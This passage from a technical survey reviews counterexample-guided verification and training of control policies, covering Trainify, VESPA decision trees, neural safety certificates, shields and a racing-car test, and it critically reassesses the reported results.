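| −0.5 to 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| −1 to −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 to 0 |

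The verifier only has to shift each piece by a fixed amount, so the range it computes, −0.5 to 0.5, is exact. After the second step the range is −0.25 to 0.25 and stays there, which proves safety for an unlimited horizon. But the new policy controls the state less well than the original, which brings it ever closer to zero. Under the new policy, a state that starts at 0.1 moves to −0.15, then back to 0.1, and so on forever.

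The verifier also has to split every set that crosses a border between regions, so the number of sets can grow quickly. With eight regions, one set could become more than a billion in ten steps. In practice, most sets lie within one or two regions, so the growth is usually much slower.

### Trainify: refining the grid where the proof fails

In formal verification, an abstraction groups many states into one and checks the smaller system. If the check fails, the verifier can split the groups involved in the failure and try again, a technique known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It normally leaves the system itself unchanged. For example, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, refine the groups to verify a neural policy that is already trained. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Trainify*, made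 the groups part of the policy, so that refinement also changes what it can learn. Their loop has four steps:

1. Divide the state space into cells. Train a network that receives the lower and upper limits of the current cell instead of the exact state, so that it gives the same action throughout the cell.
2. Build a graph with one node per reachable cell. For each cell, compute a box that contains every possible next state, and draw an arrow to each cell that the box overlaps.
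3. Check the specification on the graph. If it holds for all paths through the graph, it also holds for all real runs, because the arrows cover every real transition.
4. If the check fails, halve the cells where it failed and resume training on the finer grid.

Halving a cell along all n state variables would replace it with 2ⁿ smaller ones. Trainify therefore splits only along the variables that appear in the specification.

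Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a car in a valley that has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. Its state consists of a position p and a velocity v, and the dynamics are

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + vₜ, vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + aₜ − 0.0025 cos(3pₜ).

For the cell with p from 0 to 0.2 and v from 0 to 0.02, an action of 0.001 gives a next position between 0 and 0.22 and a next velocity between −0.0015 and 0.0189. (The paper gives −0.0035 to 0.0165 for the velocity, which does not match its formula.) On a grid of equal cells, this box overlaps four cells, including the original.

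The arrow from the cell to itself gives the graph a path that stays in the cell forever, which violates the specification "every run eventually reaches the hilltop". This counterexample is spurious, because the real car loses at least 0.00106 of velocity per step everywhere in the cell and so must leave within 19 steps.

Trainify would respond by halving the cell along p, the only variable in the specification. That never helps in this case, because however narrow the cell becomes, the box of next positions still contains it and the velocity range still overlaps 0 to 0.02. Only narrower velocity intervals could remove the arrow. Jin and colleagues did prove this specification for two networks, presumably with a grid already fine enough in velocity.

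Trainify does not test whether a counterexample is spurious before it refines the grid. Skipping this test cannot make a proof wrong, but it adds cells and rounds of training.

### What the Trainify results show

Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six control problems with two to four state variables, including cart-pole and the car in the valley. They trained ten networks and proved that the network met the specification in all 16 combinations of network and specification. For ordinary networks trained with the same algorithms, the verifier Verisig 2.0 could prove this in 8 of the 16.

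That comparison exaggerates the difference. In six of the eight remaining cases, Verisig 2.0 did not support the network or the specification. In the other two it returned "unknown", and simulation showed that the policies violated the specification, so no verifier could have proved them safe.

The restricted policies performed about as well as ordinary ones. Their average return was higher for four networks, equal for four and lower for two, and most differences were small. When Jin and colleagues added noise to the state, the Trainify policies' return fell more slowly, because a slightly wrong state often lies in the same cell as the true one.

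Network size hardly affects verification time, since the verifier queries the network only once per cell. For the car in the valley, increasing the hidden layers from 16 to 200 units raised the average verification time from 27 to 29 seconds. With Verisig 2.0 and an ordinary network, the time rose from 46 seconds to more than an hour. The number of cells matters much more. Cart-pole, with four state variables, took 54 minutes per check.

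Jin and colleagues did not compare Trainify with a grid that was fine from the start, so these experiments don't show whether the counterexamples were necessary. Later work from the same group, by Tian and colleagues, suggests that such a grid may often be enough. Their tool BBReach uses a uniform grid of fixed size and no counterexamples. To limit the number of sets, it merges neighbouring boxes into a slightly larger one. It proved that the policy reached its goal and avoided the unsafe region in all 28 cases, covering seven tasks with up to six state variables. With ordinary networks, POLAR succeeded in 24 cases and Verisig 2.0 in 11 of the 14 it supported. However, Tian and colleagues chose the grid size for each task by hand, a choice that refinement could automate.

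### Decision trees as policies

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one state variable with a threshold, such as "is the pole's angle below 0.02?" The answers lead to a leaf containing an action. All states that reach the same leaf form a box, so a verifier can split a box of reachable states along the tree's thresholds without error. Unlike a grid, a tree can have large regions where one action suffices and small ones where the choice of action needs more precision.

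Trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning because a small change to a threshold usually doesn't change the action, so it gives no gradient. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama avoided this problem in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) with VIPER, a method that first trains a network and then trains a tree to imitate it, with extra weight on states where a wrong action would lose more reward. For a toy version of the game Pong, they checked whether the tree could ever lose and found a counterexample. They removed it by making the paddle slightly longer, which changed the plant rather than the policy. For cart-pole, they proved safety for ten steps under a linear approximation of the dynamics.

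In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues extended such proofs to cover the time between decisions. They verified a tree with 177 nodes that steers a quadrotor with six state variables along a corridor. The analysis took 6.5 minutes according to the text and 84 seconds according to a table. To verify the network that this tree imitates, earlier researchers had to split the set of starting states into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues also proved that a tree with five nodes keeps a pole balanced forever.

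Verifying a tree policy is still hard in general. Schilling and colleagues prove that even with the simplest dynamics, the problem is PSPACE-complete over a limited number of steps, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Over unlimited time, it is undecidable. They also note an advantage of neural networks, which tend to give similar actions for similar states. A tree can give completely different actions on the two sides of a threshold, so a set of states that crosses it may break into pieces that move apart. In their experience, the number of such crossings affects verification more than the size of the tree.

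VESPA starts from decision trees trained with SYMPOL, a method that Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) describe in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. SYMPOL trains the tree directly with PPO. The tree makes yes-or-no decisions when it acts, but the gradient calculation treats each decision as a smooth transition around the threshold. The tree therefore doesn't need to imitate another policy, a step that often loses much of the original policy's performance.

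### How VESPA uses a failed proof

With VESPA, König and colleagues fine-tune a tree in a loop of verification, tracing back and retraining.

The verifier cuts each reachable set at the tree's thresholds, applies the action for each piece, and records the sequence of actions that led to it. It drops a set if another set with the same action contains it. Unlike BBReach, it never merges sets into a larger one, so this step adds no error, but the list of sets can become very long.

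The sets can be boxes or zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre c and several vectors gᵢ, and contains every point c + Σ ξᵢgᵢ with each ξᵢ between −1 and 1. Its sides need not be parallel to the axes, so it can express relations such as "cars further to the right are faster", which a box cannot. Linear dynamics map a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. But cutting a zonotope at a threshold usually leaves a shape that is not a zonotope, so the verifier has to enclose that shape in a larger zonotope. König and colleagues therefore use boxes for cart-pole, where the policy changes its action often, and zonotopes for MountainCarContinuous, a version of the car in the valley, where position and velocity are closely linked.

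When a set leaves the safe region, VESPA takes the part outside it and applies the dynamics in reverse, once for each recorded action. For cart-pole it goes back ten steps, a number König and colleagues chose from 2, 6, 10 and 14 by testing on separate policies. The right number depends on the system, and the braking car needs twenty.

Half of the fine-tuning episodes then start in one of the traced regions, chosen with equal probability regardless of size. The rest start in the ordinary start set. The mixture resembles that of ε-retrain, which gathers its retrain areas from violations in simulation. Each episode lasts only for the remainder of the 200-step horizon. For example, if a violation occurs at step 65, training starts from step 55 and runs for at most 145 steps.

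After 100,000 simulated steps, the verifier checks the new tree. On cart-pole, the new tree replaces the old one only if the verifier can prove it safe for at least as many steps. On MountainCarContinuous, the specification is that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps. VESPA divides the start positions into 16,384 intervals and accepts a new tree only if the verifier can prove that it meets the specification on a larger share of them. Fine-tuning can still damage the policy, but VESPA discards the result if the proof gets worse.

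### The loop without counterexample starts

König and colleagues also ran the loop with every episode starting in the ordinary start set. They kept everything else the same, including the verifier, the rule for accepting a new tree and the random seeds. Any systematic difference in the results must therefore come from the counterexample starts.

On cart-pole, they fine-tuned 24 trees with two seeds each, for up to 11 rounds. The number of verified steps is a lower bound in every row except the first.

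| Cart-pole, mean of 48 runs | With counterexample starts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Verified steps before fine-tuning | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| After one round | 79.0 | 70.7 |
| After two rounds | 85.1 | 74.5 |
| At the end | 92.7 | 85.2 |
| Runs stopped by the memory limit | 40 | 26 |
| Return before fine-tuning | 496 | 496 |
| Return at the end | 423 | 477 |

Retraining and accepting only trees with equal or better proofs added at least 21.4 steps on average without counterexample starts, and at least 28.9 with them. The difference was greatest early on. After two rounds, the counterexample starts had doubled the gain, and the loop without them needed ten rounds to reach the same number of steps.

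The experiment does not show how much of the 21.4-step gain came from the extra training and how much from selecting better trees. Part of the gain may also come from the penalty of 100 for the first unsafe state, which both versions of the loop had and the original training lacked.

The memory limit makes the final difference of 7.5 steps hard to interpret. As the policy improves, the verifier must track more sets for longer. If it runs out of memory, the run ends, and its result is the number of steps proven so far. This number is a lower bound, and the difference between two lower bounds can be larger or smaller than the true difference. If one policy ran out of memory at step 90 and another was found to fail after step 95, either could be safer. The limit stopped more of the runs with counterexample starts than of the other runs, so more of their gain probably went unmeasured. It also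 ended their training earlier, while many of the other runs continued to improve.

Comparing runs that began with the same tree and seed gives a clearer result. After three rounds, the version with counterexample starts was ahead in 26 pairs and behind in 5. At the end, it was ahead in 14 and behind in 2, and the other 32 pairs were tied or could not be ranked. The pairs are not independent, because the 24 trees come from only 12 trained policies, each in a full and a pruned form that behave identically. König and colleagues also left out 13 policies for which the verifier ran out of memory before finding a violation, so the test covers only trees in which the verifier could find one.

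No tree was proven safe for all 200 steps, and the loss of return is also a safety problem, because cart-pole gives one point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, up to 500. An average return of 423 means that some runs failed before the end, even though the policies had longer proofs. König and colleagues suggest that the return fell because fine-tuning episodes stop at step 200. Both versions have that limit, but episodes that start from a counterexample are even shorter, which could explain why the return fell further in the version that uses them. The medians were 492 and 500, so most of the loss came from a minority of policies whose returns fell sharply.

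On MountainCarContinuous, memory was not a problem. The table shows the results of 60 runs for each version.

| Round | Fully proven, with counterexample starts | Fully proven, without | Mean share of starts proven, with | Mean share of starts proven, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 13 | 87.2% | 85.9% |
| 2 | 36 | 23 | 94.5% | 92.8% |
| 3 | 45 | 32 | 98.0% | 96.5% |
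| 4 | 49 | 39 | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| 5 | 53 | 46 | 99.6% | 99.2% |

Training was again faster with the counterexample starts, but the final difference of 53 to 46 successes could be due to chance. Both versions succeeded in 42 pairs, only the version with counterexample starts in 11, and only the version without them in 4. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time, even if all pairs were independent. Return rose from 84 to 92 in both versions.

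The small advantage here makes sense. VESPA traces these failures back all 200 steps, so the counterexample regions are the start positions without a proof. At first these make up 44% of the start set, so ordinary sampling often finds them. When only 1% of the start set remains unproven, ordinary sampling starts there in one episode out of 100, while VESPA does so in about half of its episodes. Starting episodes from counterexamples should therefore help most with the last few failures.

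### Were the counterexamples real?

In a separate check of the original trees on MountainCarContinuous, 98.6% of the start intervals without a proof contained a simulated run that missed the goal.

The evidence for cart-pole is less reassuring. The over-approximation in a single step is typically at most 0.02% of the width of the box. But if a box extends even slightly into a neighbouring leaf, the verifier adds a piece with a different action, and over many steps these pieces can lead to states that the real system never reaches. König and colleagues took the part of the start set that led to the first violation, split it into 16 smaller boxes and verified each one. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes were safe beyond the step of the original violation, so the violation reported at that step was spurious.

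They conclude that this does not impair fine-tuning, because the counterexamples clearly improved the results. That conclusion is fair for training, as a spurious counterexample may still lie close to a real failure. But the same issue affects how to interpret the number of verified steps, since some of the increase may come from trees that are easier to verify rather than safer.

### Twelve failures in 100 million

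König and colleagues also verified 21 trees made with VIPER. One, with a depth of 10, had a near-maximal return on cart-pole. When they simulated it from 100 million random start states, it failed within 200 steps in only 12 cases.

A test of 1,000 runs would have a 0.012% chance of finding such a failure, so this tree would almost certainly pass the statistical check in SMC-ES. It would also pass a proof limited to ten steps, like the one in the original VIPER work. Whether the failures matter depends on how people use the system. If 1,000 machines each started 1,000 times a day, there would be about one failure every eight days across all of them.

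Ordinary training has almost no chance of correcting such a fault, because one round of VESPA's fine-tuning contains about 500 full-length episodes and only about one start in 8.3 million fails. If a verifier returned the region around the fault, the learner could start half of its episodes there. This is the strongest reason to expect counterexample starts to help, but König and colleagues did not report fine-tuning this tree, so their experiments do not test it.

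They argue that statistical guarantees are never sufficient for safety-critical systems, which need a proof. A proof rules out the 12 failures, but only in the model of the cart and pole. At a failure rate of about one in eight million, errors in that model are probably a greater danger than the failures that random testing missed.

The verifier could not prove that another of these trees, with a depth of 9, was safe, but König and colleagues reported no failures in the same number of simulated runs. Either the tree is safe and the verifier is too imprecise to prove it, or the tree fails less than about once in 20 million starts.

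### What the restriction costs

The loss in performance depends on the task. Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL trees with ordinary networks, averaging 25 test runs for each:

| Task | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 94 | 95 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −80 | −72 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −191 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | −57 | 241 |

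The VESPA experiments use the two tasks on which trees perform almost as well as networks. On LunarLander the tree performs far worse than the network, so proving the tree safe would be of limited use. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that trees may not suit physical systems and work best where the state consists of categories. A tree compares one variable at a time with a threshold, so if the right action depends on a combination of variables, such as a stopping distance that grows with the square of the speed, the tree has to approximate a curved boundary with many small steps.

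For the braking car, suppose the tree divides the speed from 0 to 20 m/s into four equal ranges. To be safe, the car must brake early enough for the fastest speed in each range. At just over 15 m/s the car needs 22.5 m to stop, but the tree makes it brake at 40 m, the distance needed at 20 m/s. More ranges reduce this extra distance, but also give the verifier more borders at which to cut.

Grids have a similar problem as the number of variables grows. Ten intervals per variable give 100 cells for the car in the valley, 10,000 for cart-pole and a trillion for a quadrotor with twelve state variables. The verifier needs only the cells that the system can reach, but Tian and colleagues still name this growth as a limitation of their method. VESPA ran out of memory on a system with four variables, although each verification used an Nvidia H200, a data-centre graphics processor.

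A tree does have the advantage that people can read it. In one of Marton and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to cross a small grid to a goal without stepping into lava. It always succeeded in training, but its tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They retrained it with random layouts, and the new tree solved the task.

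When a policy has one action per region, a designer can also patch it exactly by changing the action in one region and leaving the rest of the policy alone. VESPA instead uses fine-tuning, which can move a threshold near the top of the tree and change the action in many regions at once, so it has to verify the whole policy again after every round.

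## Training a safety certificate from counterexamples

Most proofs described so far follow the system forward from its start states and stop at a fixed horizon. A certificate can prove safety for unlimited time. It is a function V that assigns a number to every state, and a verifier only has to check how V changes over a single step.

### Two conditions and one step

Let h(s) be a function that is positive when the state s is unsafe and zero or negative otherwise. The states with V(s) ≤ 0 form the certified set. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, require two conditions:

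1. Constraint satisfaction: if V(s) ≤ 0, then h(s) ≤ 0. Every state in the certified set is safe.
2. Forward invariance: if V(s) ≤ 0, then V(s′) ≤ 0, where s′ = f(s, π(s)) is the next state. The system never leaves the certified set.

A run that starts in the certified set is still in it after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. By the first condition, every state the run visits is safe.

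We can check this by hand with the dynamics sₜ₊₁ = 1.5sₜ + aₜ from the one-neuron example, with actions between −1 and 1 and a safe range from −3 to 3. When s is between −1 and 1, the policy is a = −s, so the state halves at every step. Outside that range, the policy applies the full action towards zero, so the next state is 1.5s − 1 when s is above 1 and 1.5s + 1 when s is below −1. The candidate certificates have the form V(s) = |s| − c.

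| c | Certified set | All states safe | Furthest next state | Stays inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −2.5 to 2.5 | yes | 2.75 | no |
| 2 | −2 to 2 | yes | 2 | yes |
| 1.8 | −1.8 to 1.8 | yes | 1.7 | yes |

The first candidate fails because a run from 2.4 moves to 2.6, 2.9 and then 3.35, which is unsafe. No c above 2 works, since every state beyond 2 drifts outwards.

For c = 2.5, the counterexamples are the states beyond 2.33, which leave the set in one step. The state 2.2 leads to a violation after four steps, but the one-step check does not flag it because its next state, 2.3, is still in the set. Removing the counterexamples lowers c to 2.33 and exposes new ones. Each round covers only a third of the remaining distance to 2, so training that removes only the current counterexamples never finishes. Training has to shrink the set past 2, for example to c = 1.8.

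### Barrier, Lyapunov and Hamilton–Jacobi certificates

A barrier certificate usually applies to systems in continuous time. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function V that is positive at every unsafe state, zero or negative at every start state, and decreasing over time wherever V = 0. A run that starts where V is zero or negative can then never reach a state where V is positive.

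A Lyapunov function, like the squared distance used for the first ellipsoid in Curr-ES, decreases at every step until the system reaches its target. It proves only that the system reaches the target, so researchers combine it with a barrier to prove that the system also avoids unsafe states on the way.

The Hamilton–Jacobi value function is the worst value of h that a run will ever reach, V(s) = max h(sₜ) over all future steps. It satisfies the recursion

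V(s) = max{h(s), V(s′)},

and its certified set is the largest that the policy allows. In the example above, with h(s) = |s| − 3, the value is |s| − 3 up to |s| = 2 and then jumps from −1 to above zero. A neural network can only approximate such a jump. Yang and colleagues therefore train a network on a discounted form of the recursion, which tends to make the certified set too large, and then correct it until it meets the two conditions. A network can meet them without solving the recursion exactly.

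### A fixed barrier and a trained policy

In *Learning Deep Neural Network Controllers for Dynamical Systems with Safety Guarantees*, Deshmukh, Kapinski and colleagues (2020) choose the barrier first and then train a policy to respect it. Their barriers are mostly ellipsoids, which they obtain from control theory and check before training. The check is necessary because some sets have no suitable policy. In one of their examples, the action affects only the first of two state variables, while the second grows by itself. The unit circle cannot be a barrier because at (0, 1) the state moves outwards whatever the action.

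Training then repeats three steps:

1. Search for network weights that minimise the worst total cost over a list of start states. The total is the cost of performing the task badly plus a large penalty for breaking the barrier condition.
2. Ask the solver dReal whether V fails to fall at any state on the barrier.
3. If dReal finds such a state, add it to the list and train again. Otherwise, stop.

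The search minimises the worst cost over the whole list of counterexamples, so old ones still count when it evaluates a new policy, much as in SMC-ES. If dReal finds no violation, this proves that none exists. If it reports one, it returns a tiny box that may not contain a real counterexample, and the learner uses the box's centre.

For a car following a path, which has two state variables, the loop needed two to four rounds and less than 25 seconds. Two systems with three variables took 35 to 47 rounds and 15 to 29 minutes. Verification failed for a cart-pole, which has four variables. Deshmukh and colleagues attribute the failure to dReal and write that its queries dominate the running time. That was true for the car and for one of the three-variable systems, a bicycle that had to stay upright, but in the other three-variable system the search for weights took four to eight times as long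 as the dReal queries.

### Training the policy and the certificate together

An ellipsoid chosen in advance may fit the task badly. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, train a second network as the certificate and adjust the policy at the same time. Their certificate proves that the system reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states on the way. For constants α > β and ε > 0, it must satisfy three conditions:

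- V(s) ≤ β at every start state.
- V(s) ≥ α at every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the goal with V(s) ≤ β, V falls by at least ε in one step.

V starts at or below β and only falls, so the run never reaches an unsafe state. V also has a lower bound, so it cannot fall forever, and the run must eventually enter the goal.

The loop starts with a policy trained by PPO. It then trains the policy and certificate networks until the conditions hold on all training points, and passes the networks to Marabou, an exact solver for ReLU networks. For each counterexample, the learner adds several nearby points to the data, so the networks change over a neighbourhood and not just at one point. A companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024), describes training the certificate alone for the first few iterations, since a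 random certificate would disrupt the policy, and giving counterexamples more weight than ordinary points.

The test task was docking a 12 kg spacecraft with another under a speed limit that decreases as it approaches. Ordinary PPO training gave erratic results. A policy with two layers of 64 units docked safely in all 4,000 simulated runs, while one with two layers of 32 units always docked but obeyed the speed limit in only 5% of runs.

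Mandal and colleagues made the certificate V easier to learn by fixing it at a low value throughout the goal and a high value throughout the unsafe region, so the network only has to learn its values in the remaining states. Without this filter, one of 25 training attempts produced a verified certificate within 12 hours. With it, all five attempts succeeded for start positions within 2 m of the target in each direction, two of five succeeded for 3 m, and none succeeded for 4 or 5 m.

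Chaining certificates extended the range much further. The first policy handles a small region around the target. Each later policy starts further out and only has to reach the region that the previous certificate covers. A chain of five covered start positions up to 11 m away in each direction and took 5.7 hours. That time counts only the fastest of five parallel attempts at each stage, so the total computation was several times larger. The original benchmark starts the spacecraft up to 150 m away, and the verified square covers less than 1% of that starting area.

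The proof barely constrains how long docking takes. With β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷, even a certificate that never fell below zero outside the goal would allow ten million steps, while most of the simulated policies docked in 50 to 60 steps on average.

Several methods that follow sets of states failed on the same task. One divided the state space into a grid of cells, as Trainify does. Mandal and colleagues chose cells that the spacecraft must leave, so no cell led back to itself, but the graph of transitions between cells still contained longer cycles, even on finer grids. These cycles prevent a proof that the spacecraft ever arrives. A certificate avoids this problem because V must decrease at every step.

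### Where gradient attacks get stuck

The exact solver is slow, and in Yang and colleagues' method it returns one counterexample at a time. They therefore run a faster search first and call the solver only when that search finds no counterexample. Training changes only the certificate and leaves their policies fixed.

A gradient attack searches for counterexamples using little compute. It starts from random states in the certified set and changes each one step by step to increase V(s′), in order to find a state whose successor lies outside the set. One control step changes the state only a little, so V(s′) and V(s) increase in nearly the same direction, and the search moves straight toward the border of the certified set. There, any further move in that direction would leave the set, so the search takes ever smaller steps and stalls. It can therefore miss any violation that lies further along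 the border. Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by turning the search direction until it runs along the border.

For a state that breaks forward invariance, the loss is V(s′) − V(s). In the one-dimensional example with c = 2.5, the counterexample 2.4 moves to 2.6, so training can correctly raise V at 2.4 or wrongly lower it at 2.6. In practice the certified set tends to shrink and sometimes becomes empty. An empty set satisfies both conditions but is useless. To counter this, training also lowers V at safe states that lie just outside the set and move into it next. With c = 1.8, for example, the state 1.86 moves to 1.79, so the set can safely include 1.86.

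This method produced verified certificates for nine tasks with two to six state variables. The certificates covered between 40% and 96% of the states from which the policy stays safe. For a four-legged robot, an earlier, unverified network gave a negative value, indicating safety, to a start state from which the robot later broke its safety constraint. The verified certificate excluded that state.

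### Mapping the violations with decision trees

A gradient attack can miss violations far from its starting points, and the learner then calls the exact solver too early. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) replace the attack with a map of the regions where the certificate fails, and keep the policy fixed.

The map builds on a method from Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. It draws random states, labels each as a violation or not, and trains many decision trees to separate the two groups. Each tree sees a different random sample of the data, so the trees divide the space differently. A leaf that contains only violations gives a box. Since a leaf with few samples may look purer than it is, the method draws n new states from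 it and keeps the box only if all of them are violations, where

n = ln δ / ln R.

For R = 99% and δ = 1%, n is 459, as in the test for clean runs. Here, passing gives 99% confidence that violations fill at least 99% of the box. The method adds boxes until they cover a chosen share of all violations.

Training the certificate then proceeds as follows:

1. At regular intervals, rebuild the map for the current certificate.
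2. Draw states from its boxes, check each one against the two conditions, and keep the real violations.
3. Retrain the certificate on them. If there are too few, also search around violations found earlier.
4. If no violation turns up for a set number of iterations, call the exact solver. It either proves both conditions, which ends training, or returns a counterexample for further training. If it reaches no verdict, training continues.

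An inaccurate box only wastes some samples, because step 2 discards false alarms. Missing a region does more harm, and the map will miss very small ones because it starts from random states. If violations fill a millionth of the state space, there is a 90% chance that 100,000 random states include none of them. The local search and the solver therefore have to find the last violations.

The solver uses mixed-integer linear programming, which represents each ReLU unit with a binary variable. It requires the certificate, policy and dynamics to be piecewise linear, so both groups replace nonlinear dynamics with a ReLU network.

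### Certified regions and training times

Clement and colleagues compared the two sources of counterexamples on four of the tasks from Yang and colleagues and on a new task with a model racing car, RoboRacer. The region is the share of truly safe states that the certificate contains. A state is truly safe if the fixed policy causes no violation within 100 simulated steps. The last column adds the training and final verification times that Yang and colleagues reported for their method.

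| Task | Region, attack | Region, trees | Time, attack | Time, trees | Time, attack, original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s | 35 s |
| Unicycle | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s | 187 s |
| Cart-pole | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s | 255 s |
| Robot arm | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s | 859 s |
| RoboRacer | none | 61.6% | timed out | 1,729 s | – |

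The robot arm, which has six state variables, shows the clearest gain in region size. The differences on the other three shared tasks are small. Clement and colleagues attribute the slightly smaller cart-pole region to boxes fitting curved borders poorly, but the gap of 0.9 percentage points is well within the variation between runs, which was almost five points.

The timing results are less convincing. The attack took 6 to 33 times as long as in the original paper, where it was faster on all four tasks than the trees are here. The hardware differed, and Clement and colleagues tuned both methods for a large region and few solver calls, not for speed. Their attack found larger regions than in the original paper. They do not say whether their attack includes the search along the border. The results show that trees were faster under this tuning, but not that they would beat an attack tuned for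 speed.

Each average covers only three runs, and some of the attack's times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10,340 seconds on the robot arm. That is impossible if every run stopped at the stated limit of 150 minutes, so the limit may have applied to something else, such as a single solver call. This uncertainty about the limit makes it hard to judge how far the attack got on RoboRacer before it timed out.

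A better test of the map replaced the boxes with random sampling from the whole state space and kept everything else the same. On the pendulum, random sampling took 1,934 iterations to produce a verified certificate, and the map took 1,563. On the robot arm, the map took 2,129 iterations, while random sampling produced no verified certificate in 5,000. This supports the idea that a map becomes more useful as the number of state variables grows, although the iteration counts leave out the time spent building the trees.

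Kranzlmüller and colleagues train on guaranteed bounds over whole sets of states, as VSRL does, instead of on counterexamples. A loss of zero proves all three barrier conditions, so no separate verification step is needed. However, every training step has to enclose the states where V = 0, which change whenever the network does. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues similarly observe that learned certificates in general shift the burden of verification without removing it.

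The methods differ in what they train:

| Method | Certificate | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deshmukh and colleagues | fixed in advance | trained |
| Mandal and colleagues | trained | trained with it |
| Yang and colleagues | trained | fixed |
| Clement and colleagues | trained | fixed |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | trained | none, the dynamics are fixed |

### From certificate to shield

A certificate for a fixed policy can protect a different policy, though it does not improve the one it certifies. Suppose a machine has a nominal policy that performs well but has no safety proof, and a backup policy with a certificate. At each step, a shield predicts where the nominal action would lead. If V is zero or negative there, the machine takes that action; otherwise, it takes the backup action.

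A machine that starts in the certified set can never leave it, because the shield allows a nominal action only if the next state is in the set, and forward invariance ensures that the backup action also keeps the machine there. The nominal policy can be anything, including a network taken directly from reinforcement learning. The filter of Yun and colleagues has to simulate the backup policy into the future, whereas this shield evaluates V once.

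For the braking car, V can be the stopping distance minus the distance to the wall, v²/10 − d. At 41 m from the wall and 20 m/s, V is −1. Holding that speed for a tenth of a second would bring the car to 39 m, where V is +1, so the shield brakes instead. Braking brings the car to 39.025 m at 19.5 m/s, and V stays at −1. The one-step filter failed here because it checked only for a collision in the next state, while V also accounts for whether the car can still stop in time.

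The guarantee holds only if the machine behaves as the models predict. The shield relies on its prediction of the next state for the nominal action. For the backup action, it relies on the network that replaced the real dynamics during verification. Clement and colleagues assume this network is exact throughout the certified set, and suggest verifying with a safety margin to allow for errors.

In the one-dimensional example, such a margin requires a smaller certified set. With c = 1.8, the furthest next state is 1.7, so the proof still holds with an error of up to 0.1 per step. With c = 2 there is no margin, and even the smallest outward error at the border starts a drift towards a violation. The largest certified set therefore tolerates the least model error, which a comparison of region sizes does not show.

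### The racing car

Clement and colleagues tested the shield on RoboRacer, a one-tenth-scale car. The nominal controller followed a planned path around obstacles, and the linear backup controller steered towards the middle of the free space. The researchers compared the shield with each controller on its own in five simulated runs with random obstacles, disturbances and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds. They could not compare shields from the two training methods because the gradient attack had produced no verified certificate for this task.

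| Controller | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Nominal | 5 of 5 |
| Backup | 4 of 5 |
| Shield | 0 of 5 |

The shield overrode the nominal controller 58% of the time on average. Five runs without a failure are weak evidence of safety, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 60% at 99% confidence.

The backup collided four times, although its certificate guarantees that it keeps the car safe forever from any state in the certified set. In those runs, the car must have started outside the set, or the simulator must have differed from the verified model. One likely cause is that the model treats the free space on either side of the car as constant, whereas on the track it narrows at each obstacle. An obstacle can therefore put the car outside the certified set without any control error. For such cases, Clement and colleagues added emergency braking, which the proof does not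 cover. The five collision-free runs therefore tested the shield and the braking together.

They then used the same certificate on a physical car, on a track it had not driven before. The car followed its path closely when the track was clear and avoided all six obstacles in a second run.

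## Repairing a trained policy after a failed proof: ReachECO

A policy that fails verification may still act correctly in almost every state, so a repair should change only the few bad actions. Retraining rarely does this, because it can change a network's output everywhere. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) fine-tuned a handwritten-digit classifier until it correctly classified 50 images it had previously gotten wrong. Its accuracy on the test set fell from 98% to 67%.

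VESPA limits such damage by discarding any retrained tree whose proof gets worse. ReachECO, which Kresse and colleagues published in November 2026, instead changes the action only in regions where the proof requires a different one. Two earlier methods relied on retraining but tried to give the learner better information about each counterexample.

### Counterexamples labelled by a planner

A counterexample shows that a run went wrong, but not what the policy should have done. Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training*, got the missing answers from a model-predictive controller (MPC). An MPC uses a model of the dynamics to plan several steps ahead, applies the first planned action, and then plans again. This is reliable but slow, so they trained small networks to imitate it:

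1. Ask the MPC for its action in a sample of states, and train the network on the answers.
2. Search for runs that leave the permitted region, using random starts followed by gradient steps towards the region's boundary.
3. Ask the MPC about the states along each failing run, and keep the answers that differ clearly from the network's action.
4. Add them to the earlier data, retrain on everything, and search again.

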